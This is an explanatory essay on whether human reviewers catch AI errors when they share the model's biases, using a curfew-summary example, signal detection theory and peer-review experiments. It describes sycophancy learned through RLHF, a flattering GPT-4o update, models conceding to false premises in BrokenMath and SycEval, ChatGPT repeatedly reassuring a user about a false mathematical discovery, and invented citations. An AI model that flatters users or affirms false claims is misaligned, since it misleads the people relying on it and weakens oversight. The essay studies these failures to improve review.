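# Whether human review can catch AI-generated errors when reviewers share the model's biases or have their own

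## What human review of AI output is, and how a reviewer can share an error

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced, such as a text, a piece of code, a research finding or a decision about someone's benefits, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can accept, correct or reject the output. Review is part of human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in.

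Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human review of AI output into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. For example, a radiologist reading an AI-generated report notices that it lists a finding the scan doesn't show, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. This job is new to many professionals. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing them, with a tool drafting the diagnosis or the letter to the patient and the clinician doing the final check.

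Laws and forum rules already rely on human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the Portuguese law firm MLGTS, Article 50 has required publishers since August 2026 to disclose that a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In nearly all cases, the discussion forum LessWrong lets AI agents post only alongside a human who puts real thought into the content and vouches for it.

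A reviewer can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a sound statement. The miss rate is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to flag, so someone who finds six of the eight false statements in a document has a miss rate of 25 per cent. The miss rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who flags every sentence has a miss rate of zero without distinguishing errors from sound statements.

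Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate the two failures. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person tells errors from sound statements, from response bias, how readily they report an error on given evidence. The textbook measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound statements that they flag, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who flags 80 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of sound statements scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A colleague who flags 90 and 20 per cent also scores 2.12. The two are equally good at telling errors from sound statements, but the colleague flags statements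 more readily.

Someone who measures a room several times with a tape gets some readings a little too long and others a little too short. This is random error, and averaging the readings reduces it. If the first two centimetres of the tape have broken off, every reading comes out two centimetres too long. This is systematic error, which recurs in the same direction, so averaging repeated judgements does not remove it. The average of n readings has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, where b is the systematic error and s is the random scatter. If b is 2 cm and s is 1 cm, going from one reading to a hundred lowers the typical error from 2.24 cm to 2.00 cm. Further readings cannot bring it below 2 cm, even if a second person takes them with the same tape.

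When a reviewer misses an error through a lapse of attention, a colleague who is alert at that line will probably catch it. But a false belief held by the whole office leads every reviewer there to make the same mistake, so adding another of them doesn't help.

### One false figure, three reviewers

Suppose a city council asks a model to summarise the research on night-time curfews for teenagers. According to the draft, police in a neighbouring city arrested 5 per cent of its teenagers in the year before a curfew, and the rate then fell by 20 percentage points. In the study behind that figure, the rate actually fell from 5 per cent to 4, which is a drop of 20 per cent but only one percentage point. Three people check the draft and approve it, although anyone could see without the study that a rate of 5 per cent cannot fall by 20 percentage points.

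One is a councillor who campaigned for a curfew. She knows what a percentage point is and would find the mistake in half a minute if she looked, but the figure agrees with what she has been telling voters, so she reads on. For her it is a congenial error, one that agrees with what the reviewer already believes or wants to be true. She misses it because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount what contradicts it. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, stresses that people usually do this unwittingly. Unlike an attorney who builds a one-sided case on purpose, the councillor thinks she is checking a document. Nickerson adds that people also favour hypotheses in which they have no stake, so a reviewer without politics can show the same bias.

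He attributes part of the fault to how people weigh evidence. The weight of an observation D for a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio p(D|H)/p(D|not-H), which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. People often consider only the numerator. The councillor sees that the draft cites a university study and feels reassured. But a draft with a wrong figure would be just as likely to cite a study, so the ratio is near 1 and the citation should not reassure her.

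Over many drafts, the councillor may also show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes. Unlike confirmation bias, which covers evidence of every kind, selective adherence concerns only which advice a person takes, whether from a machine or a human expert. If she readily approves summaries that favour curfews and sends back the rest, her many corrections will make her look like an independent check on the model, even though they all favour curfews.

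The second reviewer, a policy officer, has no view on curfews. He has used the tool for months and seldom found anything wrong, and he has eleven more drafts to read by five o'clock. He shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. AHRQ associates it with time pressure and heavy workload, and notes that people also become less watchful when a system rarely errs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it. If 99 figures in 100 are right, trusting any one of them is a good bet, but the council employs him to catch the one that is wrong.

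The third, a press officer, never studied statistics and thinks "per cent" and "percentage points" mean the same thing. She could read the sentence ten times without seeing the error. This is a blind spot, a kind of error that a reviewer cannot see however hard they try, because they lack the knowledge or share the assumption behind it. Her sensitivity to such errors is zero, and telling her to be stricter would only make her raise more false alarms. If she had known that she couldn't judge the sentence, she might have asked someone. Or she might have followed the strategy that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper also titled *Confirmation Bias*, which is to answer the question oneself if one knows the answer and otherwise defer to the model. But deferring adds nothing to the model's accuracy on the questions where the reviewer is weakest.

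All three reviewers approve the draft, but small changes to the case would show that their failings differ. The councillor would have checked the study if the draft had said that arrests rose by 20 points. The policy officer would have looked more carefully if a new intern had written the draft. A morning's course in statistics would help only the press officer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The press officer lacks epistemic access, meaning the ability to know what she would need to know. The councillor has that, and her problem is closer to one of intentions, however sincere she is. Real reviewers will often have more than one of these failings.

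### How reviewer and model come to hold the same error

The model's error and the reviewer's weakness, which this section has so far treated as unrelated, often have a common origin.

The simplest way for a reviewer to share a model's error is to have learned it from the same source. Developers train language models on a vast body of human-written text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) assumes contains errors and half-truths. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) lists the repetition of widespread human misconceptions as a standard kind of model error. If newspapers have claimed for years that curfews halve youth crime, the model and the councillor both learned the claim from them, so its familiarity to her is no evidence that it is true. People and models may also share habits of inference, since *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that they make similar reasoning errors.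 The overlap is not total, because *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that training would produce errors even from flawless text, and a reviewer has no particular reason to believe in a dissertation title that a model made up.

A second origin of shared error is training on human approval. After the first round of training, developers have the model produce pairs of answers and, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) notes, ask people called raters which answer is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is weak because it uses approval as a stand-in for correctness. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that raters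 may bring idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots to the task. All of these can put systematic error into the training signal.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where human judgement is unreliable, the errors that remain after such training will resemble those that people do not spot. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 plain and 50 subtle, and raters catch 80 per cent of the plain ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. A reviewer who catches errors at the same rates would miss 55 of the 100. If training then removes every error the raters caught, 10 plain and 45 subtle errors remain. The same reviewer misses about 42 of these 55, so the miss rate rises from 55 to 77 per cent although the reviewer has not changed. Fewer errors get through in total, but a miss rate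 measured before the training would understate the share that the reviewer now misses.

Training on human approval also teaches a model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Raters tend to prefer answers that endorse the view in the question, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and further training strengthens the tendency to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* holds that no amount of preference data can remove it, because a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to the training that would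 stop the increase in agreement, but notes that the earlier evidence on causes is mostly observational.

Sycophancy can bias a draft toward the views of the person who will review it. If the councillor herself typed "summarise the evidence that curfews work", the draft will tend to favour her view, and she then checks it. A colleague who had asked neutrally might have received a different draft.

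A reviewer who did not already hold an error can pick it up from reading the output. The EDPS warns that a system's output frames the choices a person sees and nudges them towards a conclusion, especially when they feel unqualified to object. AHRQ describes a related problem, functional fixedness: once a tool has suggested a plausible diagnosis, a clinician is less likely to think of a rarer one. Before opening the draft, the policy officer might have guessed that a curfew lowers arrests slightly, if at all. After reading "20 points" in the draft, the officer would feel that cutting the figure to 15 was a bold correction. The EDPS says that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

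These origins matter when choosing another reviewer. A colleague who grew up reading the same newspapers will probably miss a mistake that came from them. A colleague who distrusts curfews and did not write the prompt has a fair chance of catching a sycophantic error. The draft itself influences anyone who reads it before forming a view. Statisticians call two judges' errors correlated when the judges err on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of false statements, chance alone would lead both to miss the same 4 per cent. If both missed the same 15 per cent, that would suggest they have something in common. Researchers have measured such overlap between models as well as between people.

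### Three positions

One view is that a single careful reviewer is enough if they check the output and take responsibility for it. The essayist Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* takes this approach, requiring whoever posts AI text to verify its references and fix its faults first. A second view is that any single reviewer will let through errors that suit their beliefs or fall in their blind spots, so several reviewers with varied backgrounds are needed. A third is that reviewers share too many errors with one another and with the model for varied backgrounds to be enough.

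They differ first on how much care can help. If the councillor would have caught the figure by trying harder, the remedy is a stricter reviewer, and experiments on whether people pass errors that suit their own views are directly relevant. They also differ on how much different people's mistakes overlap, which matters because a second reviewer helps only to the extent that they catch errors the first one passed.

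The last disagreement is over what to do about an error that every available reviewer would pass. One answer is an external check, which tests the output without relying on a reviewer's opinion, such as by running code, looking up a source or verifying a formal proof. Another is scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, such as splitting a hard question into easier ones or having two models argue opposite sides. Looking up the study would settle the curfew figure in a minute, but whether one study of one city should sway the council at all is a matter of judgement and can't be looked up.

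## The view that one careful reviewer is enough

None of the three people who approved the curfew summary opened the study behind it. People who think one careful reviewer is enough believe this explains most of the failure. In their view, the councillor or the policy officer would have found the mistake if they had opened it, and a fourth colleague who didn't open it either would only have added another approval. They would rather put the effort into getting one person to check properly.

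A careful reviewer often has knowledge that the model lacks. The policy officer might remember that the neighbouring city changed how it recorded arrests in the year of its curfew, which would spoil the comparison even if the figures in the draft were copied correctly. A doctor has seen the patient, and a programmer knows that the column labelled "date" in the company's database holds the delivery date. A colleague without that knowledge would miss these errors, so finding the right reviewer matters more than finding several.

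### Errors that anyone can look up

A reviewer can check for some errors regardless of her beliefs. The standard example is a citation to a work that does not exist. If a model invents a study that supports curfews, a reviewer who favours curfews will not find it when she searches for the title, and neither will one who opposes them. Her beliefs can still affect whether she searches at all, so requiring her to look up every reference will help more than advising her to keep an open mind.

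Invented citations have reached the published literature. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 papers containing them at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 30 in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most appeared at a single 2026 conference, where 2.3 per cent of papers had at least one. Most of the references that looked suspicious were harmless variants or ordinary mistakes, so a reviewer who rejected them all would have raised many false alarms.

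These errors seem to get through mainly because nobody checks for them. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. If three reviewers drawn at random from such a group read a paper, there is about a 45 per cent chance (0.767³) that none of them checks the references thoroughly. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but one person who looks up every reference would clearly do better than that panel.

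Searching for a cited paper's title shows only whether the paper exists. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code almost never invent one, but they still make small errors in the details and cite real papers for claims that those papers do not support. To catch an unsupported claim, a reviewer has to read the paper and judge what it shows, so the reviewer's knowledge and beliefs matter again.

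### One name to answer for the text

When one named person has approved a text, everyone knows whom to ask about an error in it, whereas each of five reviewers may assume that another one checked the references. Several communities have written rules that make the author responsible for errors, so the author becomes the reviewer of whatever the model produced.

Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (LLM stands for large language model) is the simplest version of this view. AI text "must be improved by a human before posting", unless someone posts it openly as a sample of a model's writing. The author must check that the references exist and support what the text attributes to them, and that the text makes sense. If a model edited the author's own draft, the author must also check that the edits are improvements. Gwern would treat anything less as spam, to be voted down and banned.

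LessWrong adopted a similar rule in March 2025, requiring authors to add significant value to what the model produced and vouch for everything in the result. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* quotes the accompanying guideline, which asked authors to spend at least one minute per 50 words (20 minutes for a 1,000-word post) and to leave out any information that they could not verify, had not verified or did not understand. An author who knows that they can't follow the statistics would therefore leave them out, but the press officer would keep them because she believes that she understands "percentage points".

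The same post announced the 2026 revision, under which vouching for AI text no longer makes it the author's own. Text written by a model now counts as "LLM output" even after a person has edited it, and authors must put it in a labelled block. The rule exempts human writing that a model has lightly corrected, as well as facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help and then wrote up in their own words. The moderators reason that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident in a claim, an author who only approved the sentence may have no answer.

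In the comments on the announcement, one person suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including some of the forum's most highly rated users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Another commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating each one, having a model tidy it up and then editing the result. They saw no loss of quality at the time, but later reread the drafts, found them "basically useless" and rewrote them by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation. Because they already understood the points, they had not noticed how much other readers would need explained. This is only one anecdote and a moderator's impression, but the commenter had edited every draft and still missed the problem.

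arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has attached a penalty to the author's signature. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out the terms in a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Everyone who signs a paper answers for the whole of it, whatever tool produced the text. That includes errors, plagiarism, and biased or misleading content. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a model generated, arXiv bans them for a year. A moderator has to flag the case and a section chair has to confirm it independently, according to ETV Bharat (2026), and the authors can appeal. Dietterich wrote that banned authors must afterwards get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier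 (2026): arXiv asks this only in some cases, and typically stops after three such papers.

Authors vouch for much more than this ban can enforce. Dietterich's examples of incontrovertible evidence, quoted by 404 Media, are invented references and stray chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. Anyone can recognise these without knowing the field. An author who passes a slanted summary of the evidence because it suits them is just as responsible for it, but a moderator could hardly prove from the text that they had failed to check. The penalty therefore gives authors the most reason to catch the errors that are already easiest to spot. Even for invented references, the research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the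 rule at scale.

The ban may also affect authors who never used a model. Nicole Sharp, in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills*, admits to having taken the shortcut of copying a reference from a trusted paper without looking it up. If that reference is invented, the author who copied it and all their co-authors risk a ban. She does not think the policy is wrong, and concludes that researchers will have to slow down and check more.

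arXiv usually holds all of a paper's authors jointly responsible, so its rule does not literally require a single reviewer. But for a collaboration of thousands, CERN Courier reports, it would not suspend everyone on the list. It would rely on the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance. This supports the accountability argument, since a sanction on thousands of people for one person's carelessness would be neither fair nor much of a deterrent. It is too early to know whether the threat of a ban has made authors more careful.

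### What a second reader costs

Adding reviewers takes time that an office may not have. If the council wants two people to read every draft but hires nobody, each person has twice as many drafts to read and half as long for each. Suppose an unhurried reader misses 10 per cent of errors and a hurried one misses 40 per cent. If the misses are independent, two hurried readers together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, which is worse than one unhurried reader. The pair does better only if each hurried reader misses less than about 32 per cent, the square root of 10 per cent. If they tend to miss the same errors, each must miss even fewer. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 10 per cent of sound statements, together they flag 19 per cent.

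arXiv's moderators are already short of time. Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and that arXiv is now limiting them because its moderators are struggling to keep up. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of papers held back for review puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. An author can check a reference once, before anyone else has spent time on the paper. Gwern makes a similar argument about forum comments, which in his view should never take the author much less effort to write than they take others to read. If 200 people each spend four minutes on a worthless post, they lose more than 13 hours between them, and the author might have prevented it with the 20 minutes that LessWrong's guideline asked for.

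This is a good argument for having the author check first, but a weaker one for having nobody check afterwards, because the author wrote the prompt and usually wants the text published.

### People working with a model

Supporters of the single reviewer most often cite an experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). It used a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with the expert standard, in this case an existing answer key.

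Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a language model. One task, MMLU, consists of exam questions from school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, consists of questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

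Each person worked alone with the model, so the result appears to directly support the view that one careful reviewer is enough. But the experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model without help. On the exam questions, that person got 84 per cent right unaided, compared with 57 per cent for the other four. The exclusion makes sense in a test of whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, but it means the published gains come from four people per task.

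Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had contributed to the participants' success. If so, the experiment would show people catching a model's errors by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts to see whether the questioning had helped. On the exam questions, people took an average of 4.52 turns in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when the person sent no messages, and each additional turn was associated with about 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

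The turn counts suggest that participants may often have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The counts alone cannot prove this, because people probably ask more about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong even if asking helped. Still, the counts make it hard to treat the 10-point gain as evidence that people are good at detecting a model's errors, because this simpler strategy could have produced much of it.

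The story questions are better evidence for relying on a single reviewer. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of turns and accuracy on these questions, and they note that the simple strategy would have been useless because nobody knew the story beforehand. People still beat the model by about 10 points, possibly because they could check parts of the story themselves in the time they had.

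On the exam questions, the simple strategy helps less as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and defers to the model on the other 60. The model gets 30 of the 40 right and 36 of the 60, so it scores 66 alone. Together they score 76, and the whole gain comes from questions that she knew and the model got wrong. A better model gets 39 of the 40 right and 54 of the 60, so it scores 93 alone and 94 with her help. She now misses 6 of the model's 7 errors (86 per cent), up from 24 of 34 (71 per cent).

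In general, the gain is k(p − a), where k is the share of questions the reviewer answers herself, p is her accuracy on them and a is the model's accuracy on the same questions. Once a exceeds p, her corrections lower the joint score. If she is wrong about 4 of the 40 answers she thinks she knows, the joint score with the better model falls to 90, three points below the model alone. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the advantage of knowing things the model doesn't will shrink as models become more capable. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so a layperson could now correct one on far fewer exam questions.

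Experiments on other tasks have found similar results. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People and AI systems together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the system was better, adding a person typically made the result worse than the system's own.

The view that one careful reviewer is enough therefore holds best for errors that a search, calculation or test run can reveal, and for reviewers who know more than the model about the matter, as a doctor may about her own patient. Even then, "careful" must mean something specific, such as looking up every reference. If it means only that the reviewer would have caught the error, the view is true by definition and gives no guidance. But the councillor could check every reference in the draft and still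 too readily accept the answer she has been giving voters.

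## The argument that a single reviewer passes errors matching their own beliefs

A reviewer who looks up every reference can still favour her own side. Suppose the councillor finds that all the sources in the curfew draft exist. One is a study of a seaside town where arrests fell after a curfew began in October. Because arrests fell, she moves on to the next reference without asking whether results from a seaside town in autumn, after the tourists have left, apply to her own city, as she might have done if arrests had risen.

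The argument against relying on a single reviewer is that the errors she misses are systematic. Nobody can examine every statement equally closely, so she has to choose where to look hard, usually without noticing the choice. Her beliefs and interests influence it, and the gaps in her knowledge limit what she can find once she looks. All of these are still present when she reads the text again, so a second reading catches few of the errors she missed.

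### Beliefs, interests and blind spots

Reviewers often have good reason to give less scrutiny to claims that match their beliefs. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that curfews reduce arrests, and studies of the question are right 80 per cent of the time. If a study supports her belief, the chance that it is right is (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 97 per cent. If a study contradicts her belief, the chance is (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31 per cent. If she has only one hour for checking, she should spend it on the study that contradicts her belief.

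The bias is hard to train away because the reviewer is following a sensible rule. But the rule is only as reliable as her 90 per cent confidence. If that confidence came from campaign leaflets, or from earlier drafts by the same model, she will miss errors that would have corrected her beliefs if she had found them.

A reviewer's interests can have the same effect even if he doesn't hold the belief. The councillor's campaign manager may doubt that curfews work but still need a favourable summary before Friday's vote. He might see the wrong figure and leave it in, but more often he will stop checking once he has something he can use. Some interests produce no slant. The policy officer, for example, wants to finish by five o'clock, so he passes errors both for and against curfews.

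Blind spots don't always produce a slant either. The press officer would miss a confusion of "per cent" with "percentage points" whether it made curfews look better or worse. A blind spot favours one side only when the missing knowledge would have helped the other. For example, if everyone in the office assumes arrests measure crime, nobody will ask whether arrests fell because the police spent their evenings sending teenagers home.

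Beliefs and interests also need different remedies. It might help to ask the councillor how she would have judged the seaside study if arrests had risen. The campaign manager already knows the answer, so the council would do better to give the review to someone else.

### What review does to the mix of errors

In a hypothetical draft with 10 errors, 4 match the reviewer's beliefs. If she misses 60 per cent of those 4 and 10 per cent of the other 6, an average of 2.4 matching errors and 0.6 others remain. Her review removes 70 per cent of the errors, but the share that match her beliefs rises from 40 to 80 per cent. An office that only counted errors would see the improvement and miss the increase in slant.

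The odds that a surviving error is congenial equal the odds before review multiplied by the ratio of the two miss rates. Here she is six times as likely to miss a congenial error as any other, so the odds go from 4:6 to 4:1. If she halves both miss rates, only 1.5 errors survive, but 80 per cent are still congenial. A reviewer who misses almost everything hardly changes the proportion of congenial errors.

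Whether the slant does harm depends on how people use the text. Someone who takes a single figure from it is better off after the review, because fewer figures are wrong in either direction. Even the errors that match the reviewer's beliefs have fallen from 4 to 2.4. Someone who reads the whole summary for an overall impression may be worse off. If a draft had five errors favouring curfews and five equally serious ones opposing them, they would roughly cancel out. The same review would leave 3 errors favouring curfews and 0.5 opposing them, so the text would have about a third as many errors but give the reader too favourable a view of curfews.

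False alarms can add to the slant. Suppose the draft also contains 40 sound statements, 20 welcome to the reviewer and 20 unwelcome. If she strikes out 5 per cent of the welcome ones and 25 per cent of the unwelcome ones, the text loses one statement on her side and five on the other. Her miss rate would not reveal this, since these deletions let nothing false through.

### When the reviewer also wrote the prompt

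An author who vouches for AI text, as LessWrong's 2025 rule required, has usually also prompted the model and can ask it for another draft. Suppose each draft has a 20 per cent chance of containing a particular error that fits her beliefs, such as a claim that curfews halve youth crime. If she generates up to five drafts, stopping when the claim appears, she will get it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If she then misses the error 60 per cent of the time, it has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the final text, compared with 12 per cent if she had reviewed the first draft.

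She may do this without intending to, feeling that the first four drafts were thin and that the fifth finally made the point properly. The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent. She would have fewer real chances if the model tends to repeat itself, and more if the prompt hints at the answer. If she compared the five drafts, she might notice that four of them left out a striking claim, which is a reason to doubt it. But she is unlikely to compare them if she only wants the one she likes.

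Sycophancy makes any one draft more likely to agree with the reviewer. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition mathematics problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues disputed models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 per cent.

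The model's concessions therefore improved the answer more often than they made it worse. But a reviewer who objects only to answers she dislikes will mostly get mistaken concessions that suit her. She also can't rely on disliking flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, and that participants rated the sycophantic answers as better. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for understanding how the problem works than for judging how common it is now.

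In August 2025, The New York Times reported an extreme case. Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, but the chatbot kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

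Brooks asked whether the claim was true, as a careful reviewer should, but he wanted the discovery to be real, lacked the mathematics to judge the answers, and was asking the model that had made the claim. Gemini was given a fresh description rather than weeks of enthusiastic conversation, so starting over may have mattered as much as changing models. His case shows that repeated checking can fail, though not how often.

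### How people judged the same evidence before AI

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper studied how beliefs affect the way people judge evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half opposed. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8.

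Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The average ratings were:

| Who gave the rating | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 |

In both years, each side rated the study that agreed with it as better. Nobody knows what a fair rating would have been, so it's unclear from the ratings which side judged badly. Supporters may have been too generous, opponents too harsh, or both.

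The 1979 experiment suggests that closer reading may not correct a reviewer's bias. When the students had seen only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards that result. They then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. After that, supporters said the study finding no deterrence had left them slightly more in favour of the death penalty (0.7 points), and opponents said the study finding deterrence had left them more against it (0.9 points). The extra detail seems to have given them reasons to dismiss results they had at first accepted.

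Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing sides further apart. Guess and Coppock dispute this because every student in the 1979 study saw the same mixture, which left no comparison group. When they randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, people shifted their views in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they started on. Among those with moderate initial views, each study finding deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study finding none lowered it by about 0.24. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that mixed evidence makes people more extreme only infrequently.

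People can thus learn something from a study they rate as poor. The rating matters more than the learning for the argument about reviewers, because a reviewer decides whether a statement is good enough to stay in the text. The 1979 result on judgements of quality held up almost unchanged 35 years later.

### Referees and an accidental mistake

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) comes closer to testing whether reviewers find errors, and not just how they rate a study, though partly by accident. Mahoney asked 75 referees to review a report of an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. He chose referees for a journal of behaviourist psychology, a school that relies heavily on rewards and mostly denied that they do this kind of harm. All the referees received the same introduction and methods. Some saw results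 in which rewards helped. Others saw the same graph with the labels on two curves swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm. Three further groups saw ambiguous results or none.

He received 67 reviews. The methods were identical in every version, but referees rated them an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. Referees who saw supportive results usually recommended accepting the paper after moderate revisions, while the average referee who saw unsupportive results wanted major revisions or rejection. One called the supportive version "a very fine study", while another found so many problems in the unsupportive version that it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

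Mahoney had also overlooked a mistake in his own manuscript. He wrote in the methods section that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and his table of results showed 12 children. Of the referees who read congenial results, 25 per cent pointed out the mistake, compared with 71 per cent of those who read uncongenial results.

Laziness is a poor explanation, because many referees put considerable effort into their reviews. One calculated an analysis of variance by hand from the invented data, and another wrote almost 2,000 words. The referees also underestimated how much their verdicts depended on who was judging. They predicted an agreement of 0.72 between referees' recommendations, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the actual figure was 0.30.

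The groups were small, however. The percentages correspond to 3 of 12 referees and 10 of 14, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more referee in the first group had noticed the mistake. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them. The groups that saw ambiguous results showed the reverse of what the argument predicts, with 54 per cent noticing the mistake when the paper's discussion favoured behaviourism and 29 per cent when it opposed it.

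Of the referees who saw no results, 36 per cent noticed the mistake, which is much closer to the 25 per cent for congenial results than to the 71 per cent for uncongenial ones. The comparison is rough, because without the table these referees had only one sign of the mistake. But it suggests that the bias came mainly from unwelcome results making referees more suspicious, and much less from welcome results relaxing them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found the same tendency in two experiments, where people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and worked harder to refute them. If the bias works this way, replacing the councillor with someone who has no opinion about curfews may help less than the argument implies, because the person who would look for the mistake is an opponent of curfews.

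A larger trial tested a related preference, for studies that find an effect over studies that find none. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, a team led by the orthopaedic surgeon Leopold gave more than 200 reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript, each with five planted errors. Reviewers strongly preferred the version with a positive finding and rated its methods more highly, although the methods sections were the same. They found an average of 0.41 errors in that version and 0.85 in the other, missing about 92 and 83 per cent respectively. A positive finding doesn't necessarily match a reviewer's beliefs, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of beliefs. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a later study that also found a preference for positive results, though not a huge one.

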